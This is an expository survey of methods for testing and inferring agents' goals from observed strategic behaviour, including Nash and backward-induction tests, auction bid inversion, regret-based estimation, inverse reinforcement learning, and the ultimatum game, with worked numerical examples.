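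How much a test can refute depends on what the observer assumes about equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the players reach when there are several. Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, notes that if data fail a test because the theory implies an equilibrium that is missing from them, a defender of the theory can reply that the players happened not to play it. Carvajal studied players who choose a number from a range, such as a price, and did not assume that the observer had seen every equilibrium or every version of the game. Under these conditions, some data sets would still refute Nash play, but so few that an investigator should expect, before looking at the data, that they will pass.

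### Opposed goals and shared goals

Sprumont's method can also test for a particular kind of goal. Lee asks when the choices could come from two players whose goals are directly opposed. Players can have opposed goals even when the money at stake is not zero-sum, for example if each wants to earn more than the other. Lee shows that Nash play between such players must satisfy one extra condition, interchangeability. If (a, x) and (b, y) are both equilibria, then (a, y) and (b, x) must be too.

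The payoffs of 2 and 1 in the example above violate this condition, because only (a, x) and (b, y) are equilibria. The row player prefers (a, x) to (b, x) and (b, y) to (a, y). The column player prefers (b, y) to (b, x) and (a, x) to (a, y). If their goals were opposed, the row player would also prefer (b, x) to (b, y) and (a, y) to (a, x). These four preferences form a cycle, so no payoff function can represent them. An observer with a complete list of equilibria could therefore reject the idea that each player wants only to outscore the other, without knowing how much either player values any outcome.

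Cooperation between the players is harder to rule out. Sprumont considered two players who choose a single combination of actions in each version of a game. He showed that if their choices fit Nash equilibrium under some preferences, they also fit cooperation under some preferences. Cooperation here means choosing an outcome that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't tell from such choices whether each player is pursuing their own goal or both have agreed on a joint plan.

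### When some versions are missing

Outside a laboratory, nobody sees every version of a game. Two players with three options each already give 49 versions. *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) shows that the observer can manage with fewer. For each combination in each observed game, the observer needs to see what each player would choose if the others' options were fixed at that combination. The choices then fit some set of goals if they meet a condition much like the one for individual shoppers. A combination must be among those chosen whenever the choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that each player prefers it to everything that player could reach by switching alone.

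Without those one-player choices, a contradiction can be hard to find. Galambos gives this example, in which each game has a single reported equilibrium.

| Row player's options | Column player's options | Combination chosen |
|---|---|---|
| U, D | L, M | (D, L) |
| U, D | M, R | (U, R) |
| U | L, M | (U, M) |
| D | M, R | (D, M) |

No player contradicts itself here, but no preference for the row player between U and D when the column player picks M, which the observer never sees, would fit the choices. If the row player prefers U, then (U, M) should have been an equilibrium of the first game, because the third line shows that the column player prefers M to L when the row player picks U. If it prefers D, then (D, M) should have been an equilibrium of the second game, because the fourth line shows that the column player prefers M to R when the row player picks D.

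The contradiction appears only when we ask why the players did not choose certain combinations. For each unchosen combination, at least one player would have gained by switching, but we can't tell which player or to what. Galambos proves that checking all these possibilities is NP-complete, even with two players, so no known method is fast on every large data set.

### Games with moves in sequence

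Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, developed a similar test for games in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. The observer sees only where play ends, both in the original game and in versions with some possible endings removed. Ray and Zhou assume strict preferences and ask whether these endings fit subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player would choose a best response from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. In these games, backward induction finds that equilibrium.

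They prove that the endings fit if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

1. A player's choices between pairs of endings never form a cycle.
2. If play passes through some point, a game that starts from that point has the same ending.
3. At each point along the way, the player who moves would choose the actual ending over the one that would have followed any other move, if those were the only two endings available.

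In a simple game, player 1 either stops or passes the move to player 2, who picks left or right. The table shows three possible records of their behavior.

| Endings available | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | left | left | left |
| left, stop | left | left | left |
| right, stop | stop | stop | right |
| all three | left | stop | stop |
| **Fits backward induction?** | yes | no | no |
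| **Fits Nash equilibrium?** | yes | yes | no |

In record 2, player 2 picks left over right and player 1 picks left over stopping, so player 1 should pass. Ray and Snyder (2003), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, explain why stopping still fits Nash equilibrium. If player 1 expects player 2 to pick right, stopping is a best response. Player 2 would actually pick left, but never has to choose once player 1 has stopped. In record 3, player 1 prefers passing to stopping whichever way player 2 goes, so stopping is never a best response.

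No goals fit record 2 if we assume backward induction, but if we assume only Nash equilibrium, the record implies that player 1 likes left best, then stopping, then right. Ray and Snyder's conditions refer to particular players and moves, so they can also show where backward induction fails.

### When the observer does not know the game

Ray and Zhou's observer knows who moves when, and which moves lead to which endings. The observer in Bossert and Sprumont's *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable* (2013) lacks this knowledge and sees only which outcome results from each set of available outcomes. To explain the choices, the theorist can add any number of players, arrange their moves in any order and let the same outcome appear at several places in the game. Bossert and Sprumont proved that, with this freedom, backward induction fits any pattern of choices.

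Suppose a household chooses apples over pears, apples over plums and pears over plums, but chooses plums when all three are available. No single shopper with a consistent ranking would do this. Bossert and Sprumont's paper contains a game among five players that produces exactly this pattern:

- Player 1 moves first and chooses the left or right branch. Its ranking is apples, plums, pears.
- On the left branch, player 2 picks apples or pears, and prefers pears.
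- On the right branch, player 3 passes the move to player 4 or player 5. Its ranking is pears, plums, apples.
- Player 4 picks plums or apples, and prefers plums.
- Player 5 picks apples or pears, and prefers apples.

If one of a player's options is unavailable, the player takes the other.

| Available | Left branch leads to | Right branch leads to | Player 1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples, pears | pears | apples | apples |
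| apples, plums | apples | plums | apples |
| pears, plums | pears | pears | pears |
| all three | pears | plums | plums |

Each player has a consistent goal, but the household's choices give no evidence for any of these goals, because the theorist could have built a different game to fit any other choices. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, later extended the result to cases where several options tie, and Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extended it to choices that vary at random.

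The two results differ because the observer knows different things about the game. Nishimura (2014) says that in Bossert and Sprumont's case, the observer doesn't know the structure of the game, the number of players or their preferences. Knowing even part of this can make a test possible again. Bossert and Sprumont cite Yongsheng Xu and Lin Zhou, who found that some choices no longer fit if each outcome can appear at only one place in the game.

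Counting the possible records shows how much the knowledge matters. With three outcomes, an agent has two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible records.

| Explanation | Records that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One person with a consistent ranking | 6 |
| Backward induction in the stop-or-pass game | 8 |
| Nash equilibrium in the stop-or-pass game, with one equilibrium seen | 10 |
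| Backward induction in any game the theorist likes | 24 |

Random choices, with all 24 records equally likely, would pass the test for backward induction in the known game a third of the time, so one pass is modest evidence. Explaining odd behaviour by adding unseen players weakens the test further, unless there is separate evidence that those players exist, as there was for the virus in *Leptopilina* wasps.

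### Errors that can explain anything

Allowing for mistakes can make a test empty in the same way. In the general version of quantal response equilibrium, each player adds a random error to the payoff of each option and picks the option with the highest total. In 2008 Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that this model can fit any choice frequencies in a single game if the theorist can choose how the errors are distributed.

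A selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 by cooperating. Suppose errors raise the apparent payoff of cooperating by 2 with probability 90% and lower it by 18 with probability 10%, so that they average zero. Nine times out of ten, cooperating then looks better than defecting by 1, and the player cooperates. An observer who saw 90% cooperation could therefore explain it by selfishness, generosity or almost any other goal. Under the exponential formula in the previous section, selfishness could not explain it, because a selfish player would never cooperate more than half the time.

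Changing the payoffs while keeping the error distribution fixed also restores the test. If the loss from cooperating rises from 1 to 1.5, this player still cooperates 90% of the time, but if it rises above 2, the player stops cooperating. No fixed error distribution would make a selfish player cooperate more often as the loss grows, so an increase in cooperation would count against selfishness.

### Firms that choose quantities

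Carvajal suggested in 2004 that assuming more about how players affect one another might produce stricter tests, for instance by assuming that only the total of the others' choices matters. This is true of Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Carvajal, Rahul Deb, James Fenske and John Quah published a test for Cournot competition in 2013. The observer sees the price and each firm's output over several periods, but not the firms' costs or the demand for the product.

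The most profitable output follows the same rule as for the Texas electricity sellers, but without the advance contracts. If one more unit lowers the price by an amount s and the firm sells q units, then

price − marginal cost = s × q.

Since s depends on total output, it is the same for every firm in a given period. A firm that sells three times as much as another must therefore have three times the margin (price minus marginal cost).

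Suppose the price is $12, firm A sells 30 units and firm B sells 90. In a Cournot equilibrium, B's margin would be three times A's, and it cannot exceed $12 because marginal cost is not negative. A's margin is therefore at most $4, and its marginal cost is at least $8. In the next period the price is $6 and A sells 40 units, so its marginal cost must be below $6. If A's costs have not changed, and making more units never lowers its marginal cost, no costs or demand could make these outputs a Cournot equilibrium.

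Either period would pass the test alone. In the first, marginal costs of $9 for A and $3 for B would fit perfectly, with s equal to 10 cents. The test can fail only because the same costs have to fit both periods.

The test considers only one goal, each firm's own profit, and leaves costs unspecified. Firms that fail it might be acting as a cartel, for example, or one of them might have found a cheaper way to produce.

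### Airlines deciding where to fly

Another way to make the test stricter is to assume the direction of each effect on a firm's profit, but not its size. *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) does this for firms deciding whether to enter a market. It uses data on 7,882 airline markets, each a trip between two airports, and treats low-cost carriers as one firm and all other airlines as another. Either firm, both or neither may operate in each market.

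The researchers classified every market as high or low on three measures: the market's size and each of the two firms' presence at the airports. This gives eight kinds of market. They assumed that a firm is more willing to enter when the market is larger or its own airport presence is larger, and less willing when its rival enters.

One pair of firms with fixed payoff functions could behave in 4⁸ = 65,536 ways across all eight kinds of market, because each market has four possible outcomes. If both firms enter a small market where each has little presence, neither has a reason to leave when conditions improve for both, so a pattern in which both stay out of the better market contradicts the assumptions. The general rule, which Lazzati and colleagues call the revealed monotonicity axiom, is that a firm must be at least as willing to enter if its own conditions are at least as good as before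 and its rival is no more active. Only 482 patterns obey this rule, less than 1% of the total.

Real markets differ in ways the data do not show, so the researchers asked whether some mixture of the 482 patterns could produce the observed frequencies. They assumed the mixture of payoff functions was the same in all eight kinds of market, but made no assumption about which equilibrium firms would choose when there were two.

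The frequencies look broadly as expected. Among small markets where the other airlines had little presence, for example, both firms operated in 0.9% of those where low-cost carriers also had little presence and in 18.6% of those where low-cost carriers had a lot. The test gave a p-value of 0.138, so the data did not reject the model at the 5% level. The model excludes over 99% of the patterns, so the data could easily have rejected it.

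Lazzati and colleagues calculate that, allowing for sampling error, pairs in which neither firm responds to the other could make up at most 79% of the mixture. Some firms must therefore respond to their rivals for the data to pass the test, but in most markets both firms could be considering only their own conditions.

Assuming an exact formula for profit would have made the test even stricter, but a failure might then refute only the formula. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on two firms, one of which can have either of two advantages. With neither advantage, both firms enter 2/12 of markets and neither enters 3/12. With the first advantage, both enter 4/12 and neither enters 2/12. With the second, both enter 3/12 and neither enters 1/12. If each advantage added a fixed amount to profit in every market, the first would have to be worth more to explain how often both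 firms enter, but the second would have to be worth more to explain how often neither does. No such formula fits the data, but profit-seeking firms could have produced them if the more valuable advantage differs from market to market.

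## Estimating the goal from observed play

When several goals pass the tests in the previous section, an investigator can try to estimate which of them the agent has and how much it values each outcome. The investigator assumes the solution concept and works out which payoffs would have made the observed choices best responses. Economists have taken this method furthest with auctions, which have explicit rules, leave a record of bids and often involve only one unknown number per bidder, the item's value to that bidder.

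### From bids to values

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone bids in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Someone who bids the item's full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less, by an amount that depends on the competition.

Suppose there are n bidders whose values come independently from the same distribution. Let G(b) be the probability that a given rival bids less than b, and let g(b) be the density of bids, which measures how fast G rises at b. A bidder with value v who bids b beats all n − 1 rivals with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected profit is

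(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹.

Raising the bid slightly has two effects. The bidder pays more in every auction it would have won anyway, which costs G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ for each unit added to the bid. It also wins some auctions it would have lost, which is worth (v − b) × (n − 1)G(b)ⁿ⁻²g(b). At the best bid the two are equal, which gives

v = b + G(b)/[(n − 1)g(b)].

An analyst with enough bids can estimate everything on the right-hand side. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) used this in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* to show that the bids and the number of bidders identify the distribution of values, without any assumption about its shape. The analyst doesn't need to solve for the equilibrium, because the recorded bids already show the competition each bidder faced. The method does assume that the bidders expected that competition.

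With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium. Bids are then spread evenly between 0 and ½, so G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2. The formula gives b + b = 2b, which is the bidder's true value.

### When bidders dislike risk

The derivation assumed that bidders maximise their expected profit. Suppose instead that a bidder's payoff from a profit of x is √x, so doubling the profit less than doubles the payoff. This bidder is risk-averse and will give up some profit for a better chance of winning.

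If the rival bids two-thirds of its value, a bid of b wins with probability 3b/2, and the bidder maximises √(v − b) × 3b/2. This is largest at b = 2v/3, so bidding two-thirds of one's value is a best response to a rival who does the same. Bids are now spread evenly between 0 and ⅔. An analyst who assumes that the bidders care only about expected profit will again estimate each value as 2b, which equals 4v/3, and so overestimate every value by a third.

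More auctions of the same kind would not reveal the error, because risk-neutral bidders with values between 0 and 4/3 would produce the same bids. Varying the number of bidders might reveal it. With this payoff function and n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)v/(n − ½), which gives the following estimates.

| Number of bidders | Bid as a share of true value | Inferred value as a share of true value |
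|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 133% |
| 3 | 80% | 120% |
| 6 | 91% | 109% |

If the true values have the same distribution in all these auctions, the inferred values should too. If the inferred values shrink as the number of bidders grows, the analyst has reason to doubt the assumed goal. But outside the laboratory, better items may attract more bidders, and then the true values would differ as well.

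### Checking the estimates against known values

In an ordinary auction, researchers can't check their estimates of bidders' values because they don't know the true values. In an experiment, they can assign the values themselves. *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) used bids from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. Business students received random values between $0 and $30, and the winner of each auction earned the difference between their value and their bid. Each student submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six, and a coin toss decided which applied.

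Bajari and Hortacsu applied the formula to the bids alone and compared the results with the assigned values. With six bidders, the estimated distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the true one. With three bidders, the estimates were too high, and many lay between $30 and $40, although no student had a value above $30.

Risk aversion would produce roughly this pattern. With the square-root payoff, a value of $30 would look like $36 among three bidders and about $33 among six. But when Bajari and Hortacsu used the assigned values to measure each student's risk aversion, most students appeared less risk-averse with six bidders than with three. Each student made both bids with the same value in mind, so a fixed attitude to risk of this kind cannot explain both. Careless bidding is another possible explanation, because it cost students little. On average, they gave up an expected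 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six. The researchers concluded that it was hard to tell which model best explained the bidding, even knowing the true values.

Bajari and Hortacsu removed most of the error with a small change to the method, estimating a separate distribution of bids for each student instead of assuming one distribution for everyone. The estimated values then passed the statistical test with three bidders as well as six. Bajari and Hortacsu suggest that some students may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, but they do not know why the students differed, and they say they found the improvement by accident. The result is encouraging for the general approach, but someone studying real auctions would have no assigned values with which to check which version to trust. Estimating a separate distribution for everyone also requires many bids from each person.

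The estimates were most accurate with six bidders, partly because with that much competition everyone must bid close to their value to have a chance of winning. An observer can then estimate a bidder's value fairly well from the bid, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, but for the same reason can learn little about that attitude.

### Bidders who are still learning

Search engines sell advertising space in auctions that run constantly, and advertisers may keep changing their bids without reaching an equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) proposed estimating advertisers' values from a weaker assumption than equilibrium, namely that advertisers learn without regret. This means that over time they do about as well as the best fixed bid would have done.

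Suppose that in a simplified auction the winner pays the highest rival bid, which alternates between 4 and 8, and an advertiser that values winning at v wins only when that bid is 4. Over two rounds the advertiser earns v − 4. Always bidding high would have earned 2v − 12, and never winning would have earned 0. The advertiser therefore has no regret if v is between 4 and 8. If v were 10, it would have earned 6 when it could have earned 8, so the data make that value less plausible. More variation in the rival bids would narrow the range.

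Nekipelov and colleagues had data from Microsoft but not the advertisers' true values. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people whose values they had assigned. The participants played advertisers in groups of five, competing in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The assigned values ranged from 21 to 45 coins per click, and higher bids won positions that attracted more clicks. Half the groups used the generalised second-price auction, a payment rule common in search advertising. The other half used VCG, a rule under which bidding one's true value is always a best response.

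The bidding never settled, and players changed their bids more often as time went on. Nisan and Noti estimated each player's value from the second half of the session.

| Payment rule | Method of estimation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Least regret | 25.5% |
| Second-price | Best response to the observed bids | 28.9% |
| Second-price | A particular Nash equilibrium | 30.6% |
| VCG | Least regret | 23.4% |
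| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |

Of these differences, only the one between the first and third rows was statistically significant. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the researchers did not have to choose among several equilibria. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) weakened the assumption further, assuming only that players are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with less regret. Their method gave more precise estimates than the equilibrium methods on these auctions and on a set of simple two-player games.

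An error of about a quarter is still large, and it varied across players. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-value players bid too much, so every method tended to overestimate their values. In the second-price auctions, the least-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average, putting it at about 29 coins per click instead of 21.

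Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so the low-value players did not differ systematically from the others. The researchers suggest that these players were frustrated because sensible bidding kept them at the bottom of the page, but kept trying to win. If so, the estimates may be less wrong than they look. The experimenters knew how much money a click earned each player, but not how much the player enjoyed coming first. An estimate above the assigned value could reflect a bidding mistake or a real desire to win, and the bids alone are not enough to tell which.

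### Why mixed strategies reveal the opponent's payoffs

Bidders' choices depend directly on their own values. But when two players randomise in equilibrium, each player's choice frequencies depend on the other player's payoffs, as the chimpanzees' did, so an observer has to infer each player's payoffs from the other's choices.

Suppose a taxpayer gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 4 if an audit catches the cheating, and gets 0 by filing honestly. If the inspector audits with probability p, cheating is worth

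(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

on average. Below an audit rate of 1/5 the taxpayer would always cheat, and the inspector would want to audit more. Above it the taxpayer would never cheat, and the inspector would be wasting money. In equilibrium the audit rate is exactly 1/5, which leaves the taxpayer indifferent. The inspector's own payoffs do not appear in the calculation.

The inspector's payoffs determine how often the taxpayer cheats in equilibrium. If an audit costs the inspector 1 and catching a cheat is worth 10, auditing breaks even when one return in ten is dishonest, so taxpayers cheat 10% of the time.

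Suppose a new law raises the taxpayer's loss from 4 to 9. The equilibrium audit rate falls to 1/10, while the cheating rate stays at 10%. Taxpayers mind the larger fine so much that half as many audits are enough to keep cheating at that rate. Someone who read each side's goals from its own behaviour would wrongly conclude that the inspector had become more tolerant and that taxpayers did not mind the larger fine.

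An audit rate of 1/5 shows that a taxpayer loses four times as much by being caught as they gain by cheating successfully. It reveals only this ratio, so the rate would be the same for a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 as for a gain of 10 and a loss of 40. The inference also depends on the players being very close to equilibrium. If they make large mistakes less often than small ones, their own payoffs affect how often they choose each option, so the frequencies reflect both players' payoffs.

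### Recovering every payoff function that fits

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer players' payoffs from their observed play. The same play often fits more than one payoff function, so many researchers now try to recover all the functions that fit instead of choosing one.

Suppose the inspector announces the audit rate in advance, and a taxpayer who always gives a best response cheats when the rate is 15% and files honestly when it is 30%. Let the gain from undetected cheating be 1 and the loss from detection be L. Cheating at 15% implies that 0.85 − 0.15L is at least zero, so L is at most 5.7. Filing honestly at 30% implies that 0.7 − 0.3L is at most zero, so L is at least 2.3. Any loss between 2.3 and 5.7 fits both choices, and seeing the taxpayer's choice at 20% would narrow the range.

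Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, do the same for payoff functions with many unknown parameters. Each comparison between what an agent did and what it could have done rules out some combinations of parameter values, and the method returns every combination that remains. If none remain, it relaxes the comparisons by the smallest amount that allows at least one. It also works on a sequence of moves that never reaches equilibrium by assuming that each new move was at least roughly as good as the agent's previous one, given what the others had just done. The researchers applied this version to the advertising budgets of Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

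The range of payoff functions still needs some limit to exclude total indifference, which fits any play. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, therefore assume a formula for the payoffs with a few unknown parameters. They set up the search as a contest in which one side chooses parameters to minimize what the players could have gained by departing from the observed play, and the other side chooses the departures that maximize that gain. For a large class of games, a computer can solve this contest in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

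### How much play the observer needs

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, studied how many rounds an observer must watch to recover the full set of payoffs that fit the observed play. They found that no number of rounds is always enough when the players are in exact equilibrium.

The taxpayer example shows why. Suppose the audit rate is 20% and an observer has seen 300 returns, all honest. If the taxpayer never cheats, the loss from detection could be any amount at least four times the gain from cheating. But if the taxpayer cheats with even a 0.1% probability, exact equilibrium requires indifference between cheating and honesty, so the loss must be exactly four times the gain. A single dishonest return would therefore eliminate almost every payoff function that fitted the earlier returns. A taxpayer who cheats 1% of the time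 has about a 5% chance of filing 300 honest returns in a row. Ruling out a cheating rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 honest returns, and no finite number can rule out every positive rate.

The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability π. Suppose each player has n actions, and the observer wants the estimated set to be within ε of the true one, with at most a probability δ of failure. In the hardest cases, the number of rounds needed is at least proportional to

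log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players ever use. The second is the number needed to measure how often they use them, and it quadruples when the target error is halved.

Assuming only that play is near equilibrium also helps. If players may fall short of their best payoff by a small amount α, a taxpayer who cheats on one return in a thousand need not be indifferent between cheating and honesty, because such a rare mistake barely lowers the average payoff. Observing a rare action therefore no longer sharply shrinks the set of payoffs that fit the data. But rare actions matter more as α gets smaller, and Barbara and colleagues show that the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to 1/α.

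Extra rounds only make the estimate of the set more accurate. They don't make the set itself smaller.

### Play that no payoff function fits exactly

Real choices are usually somewhat noisy, so two observations can contradict each other. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and an observer wants to know one firm's unit cost, c. When its rival sells 4 units, the firm earns (8 − c − q)q by selling q units, so its best output is (8 − c)/2. The observer sees it sell 3.2 units, which implies a unit cost of 1.6. Later the rival sells 5 units and the firm sells 2.4, which implies a unit cost of 2.2.

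No single cost fits both observations exactly. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) choose the payoffs that minimize the sum of what each player could have gained by changing only its own action. Here, a firm that sells q units when the best output is q* forgoes (q − q*)² in profit. The total forgone profit is lowest at a cost of 1.9, where the firm forgoes 0.0225 each time, less than half a percent of its profit. An observer willing to call the firm approximately strategic can accept this estimate.

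Feik and colleagues tested the method on simulated competition among 20 firms in 7 markets. It remained accurate when they added noise to the observed outputs, while an older method, which tries to satisfy the best-response conditions directly, gave degenerate estimates. They had to fix the scale of the payoffs in advance, because shrinking every payoff would shrink the missed gains without changing what anyone wants.

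They warn that an estimate can predict play perfectly and still have the wrong parameters. In the example with two firms, suppose the observer sees only outputs and doesn't know that the price formula starts from 12. The firm's best output depends on the difference between that starting number and its cost, so a starting number of 15 and a cost of 5 would predict the same outputs as 12 and 2. Goktas and colleagues predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method. This shows that their model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model has found the sellers' true payoffs, because different payoffs can lead to the same predictions.

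### Why mistakes are informative

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an observer can learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than from one that never does. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. The inspector who announces an audit rate is a leader.

A taxpayer who always gives a best response reveals only which option is better at the announced rate, so the inspector has to keep trying new rates to find where the taxpayer switches. Suppose instead that the taxpayer makes mistakes according to the exponential formula of quantal response, with λ = 2. The odds of cheating against filing honestly are then exp(λ × the expected payoff from cheating), so the inspector can find that payoff by dividing the logarithm of the odds by λ.

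| Audit rate | Expected payoff from cheating | How often the taxpayer cheats | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 88% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

An observer who sees these frequencies and knows λ can calculate both payoffs. At an audit rate of zero, a logarithm of 2 implies that undetected cheating gains 1. At 10%, a logarithm of 1 implies that cheating has an average payoff of 0.5. If L is the loss from detection, then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L = 0.5, so L is 4. This works even though neither audit rate is close to the switching point of 20%. A taxpayer who always chose the option with the higher average payoff would have cheated every time at both rates.

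Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the leader has m actions and can observe how often the follower chooses each response, it can recover the follower's payoffs by playing m suitably different strategies, however many actions the follower has. If the leader sees only individual choices, it must repeat each strategy, but the amount of data needed remains manageable. When the follower is perfectly rational, earlier methods could need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

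The leader recovers only differences in payoff. If an audit made the taxpayer equally worse off whether or not the return was honest, the taxpayer's choices would not change, so the leader could not detect the loss.

The extra information can matter a great deal to the leader. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower always gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, so a perfect follower would never choose the second. Against a perfect follower, the leader's first action earns 0.9 and its second earns 1.1, so the leader should take the second. But if the follower chooses the inferior action, the leader's first action earns 100 and its second loses 99. Wu and colleagues cite experiments on human behaviour that put λ at 7.6, and at that level the follower would choose the inferior action 32% of the time. The leader's first action would then earn about 32 on average, and its second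 would lose about 31.

This depends on knowing how mistakes respond to payoffs. If λ is unknown, an observer can't tell a careful taxpayer with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

### Predicting how the agent will respond to something new

Machine learning researchers call a payoff function a reward and a strategy a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. They often want the reward so they can predict what the agent will do when circumstances change, but a reward that fits past behaviour perfectly may be useless for this.

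Suppose the inspector has always audited 10% of returns and has seen the taxpayer cheat 73% of the time. If λ is 2, a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 fit this rate, but so do a gain of 0.56 and a loss of zero, which would describe a taxpayer who doesn't mind being caught. The inspector could not tell these two taxpayers apart by watching for more years at the same audit rate. If it raises the audit rate to 50%, the first will cheat 5% of the time and the second 64%.

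Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, judge a learned reward by how much the leader loses when it chooses its policy using that reward instead of the true one. They prove that in some games, if the leader has only ever used one policy, no algorithm can guarantee with a probability above one half that this loss will be below a certain fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

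The leader can learn more about the follower's reward by deliberately varying its policy, choosing policies that will draw the most informative responses about the parts still uncertain. After K rounds, the loss from using the learned reward is at most roughly proportional to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds halve this limit. Provably, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest cases. The leader does not need to recover the reward exactly, because errors that never change the follower's responses do no harm.

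Researchers can check such methods directly on artificial agents, because they can write the reward themselves and then compare the estimate with it. Bergerault and colleagues tested their method on artificial games and on a simulation of wildlife protection, in which rangers try to infer a poacher's goal from how the poacher responds to their patrols. When the rangers chose patrols for the information they would yield, they estimated the reward more accurately and used it to plan better patrols. The method assumes that the poacher makes mistakes according to the exponential formula and that the poacher's reward is a weighted sum of features the rangers already know. An agent that has learned by trial and error may not meet either condition. It may also have learned to pursue something other than the reward its designers wrote, in which case an estimate that differs from the written reward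 could still describe the agent's goal accurately.

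## Separating what an agent wants from what it expects

The auction formula recovers a bidder's value only if the bidder expected the competition it actually faced. Most methods of estimating goals need a similar assumption about what the agent expected, and when the assumption is wrong, the error ends up in the estimated goal. Economists have studied this problem most closely in a game with only two moves.

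### An offer that looks generous

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money and knew this about each other, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer as little as possible. Real proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

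A purely selfish proposer in the ultimatum game may make a large offer because it expects responders to reject small ones more often, so a large offer isn't clear evidence of generosity. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and responders accept an offer of 20 half the time and an offer of 40 in 95% of cases. A selfish proposer expects to keep 0.5 × 80 = 40 units if it offers 20 and 0.95 × 60 = 57 if it offers 40, so it offers 40. These rates are invented, but they are not far from real ones. UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* reports that responders reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time and rarely reject offers of 40% to 50%.

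Even a selfish proposer may offer an equal split. If everyone accepts 50, the proposer is sure to keep 50, which is less than the 57 it expects from offering 40. But a proposer who believes that only 80% of responders would accept 40 expects 48 from that offer, so it does better by offering 50.

The responder's choice is easier to interpret because the responder moves last and knows the offer. Rejecting 20 means choosing nothing over 20. Someone who does this isn't maximising their own money, as long as they understand the rules and expect no consequences after the game. They might want to punish the proposer, dislike having less, or resent that the proposer passed up a fairer split. An acceptance is less informative, because selfish and fair-minded responders would both accept 40.

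### Manski's six proposers

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002) that, in games of proposal and response, offers alone cannot separate goals from beliefs. *Measuring Expectations* (2004) restates the argument with six types of proposer. Some maximise their own money. Others maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness because the product is largest when the shares are equal. Each goal is paired with each of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance depends on the offer, c. With 100 to divide, the six types make these offers.

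| Proposer's goal | Chance rises from 50% at c = 0 to 100% at c = 50 | Chance is c/(100 − c), reaching 100% at c = 50 | Chance is c/100, reaching 100% at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own money** | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| **Product of both payoffs** | 50 | 50 | 67 |

Four of the six types offer an equal split. For example, the selfish proposer in the last column expects a payoff of (100 − c) × c/100, which is largest at c = 50.

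Economists usually handle this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Manski finds this assumption implausible in many settings. A proposer trying to predict responders has the same problem as an economist with limited data, and economists often fail to learn such probabilities or disagree about them. In his example from education research, young people ignore their own ability when estimating how much a degree would raise their earnings. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

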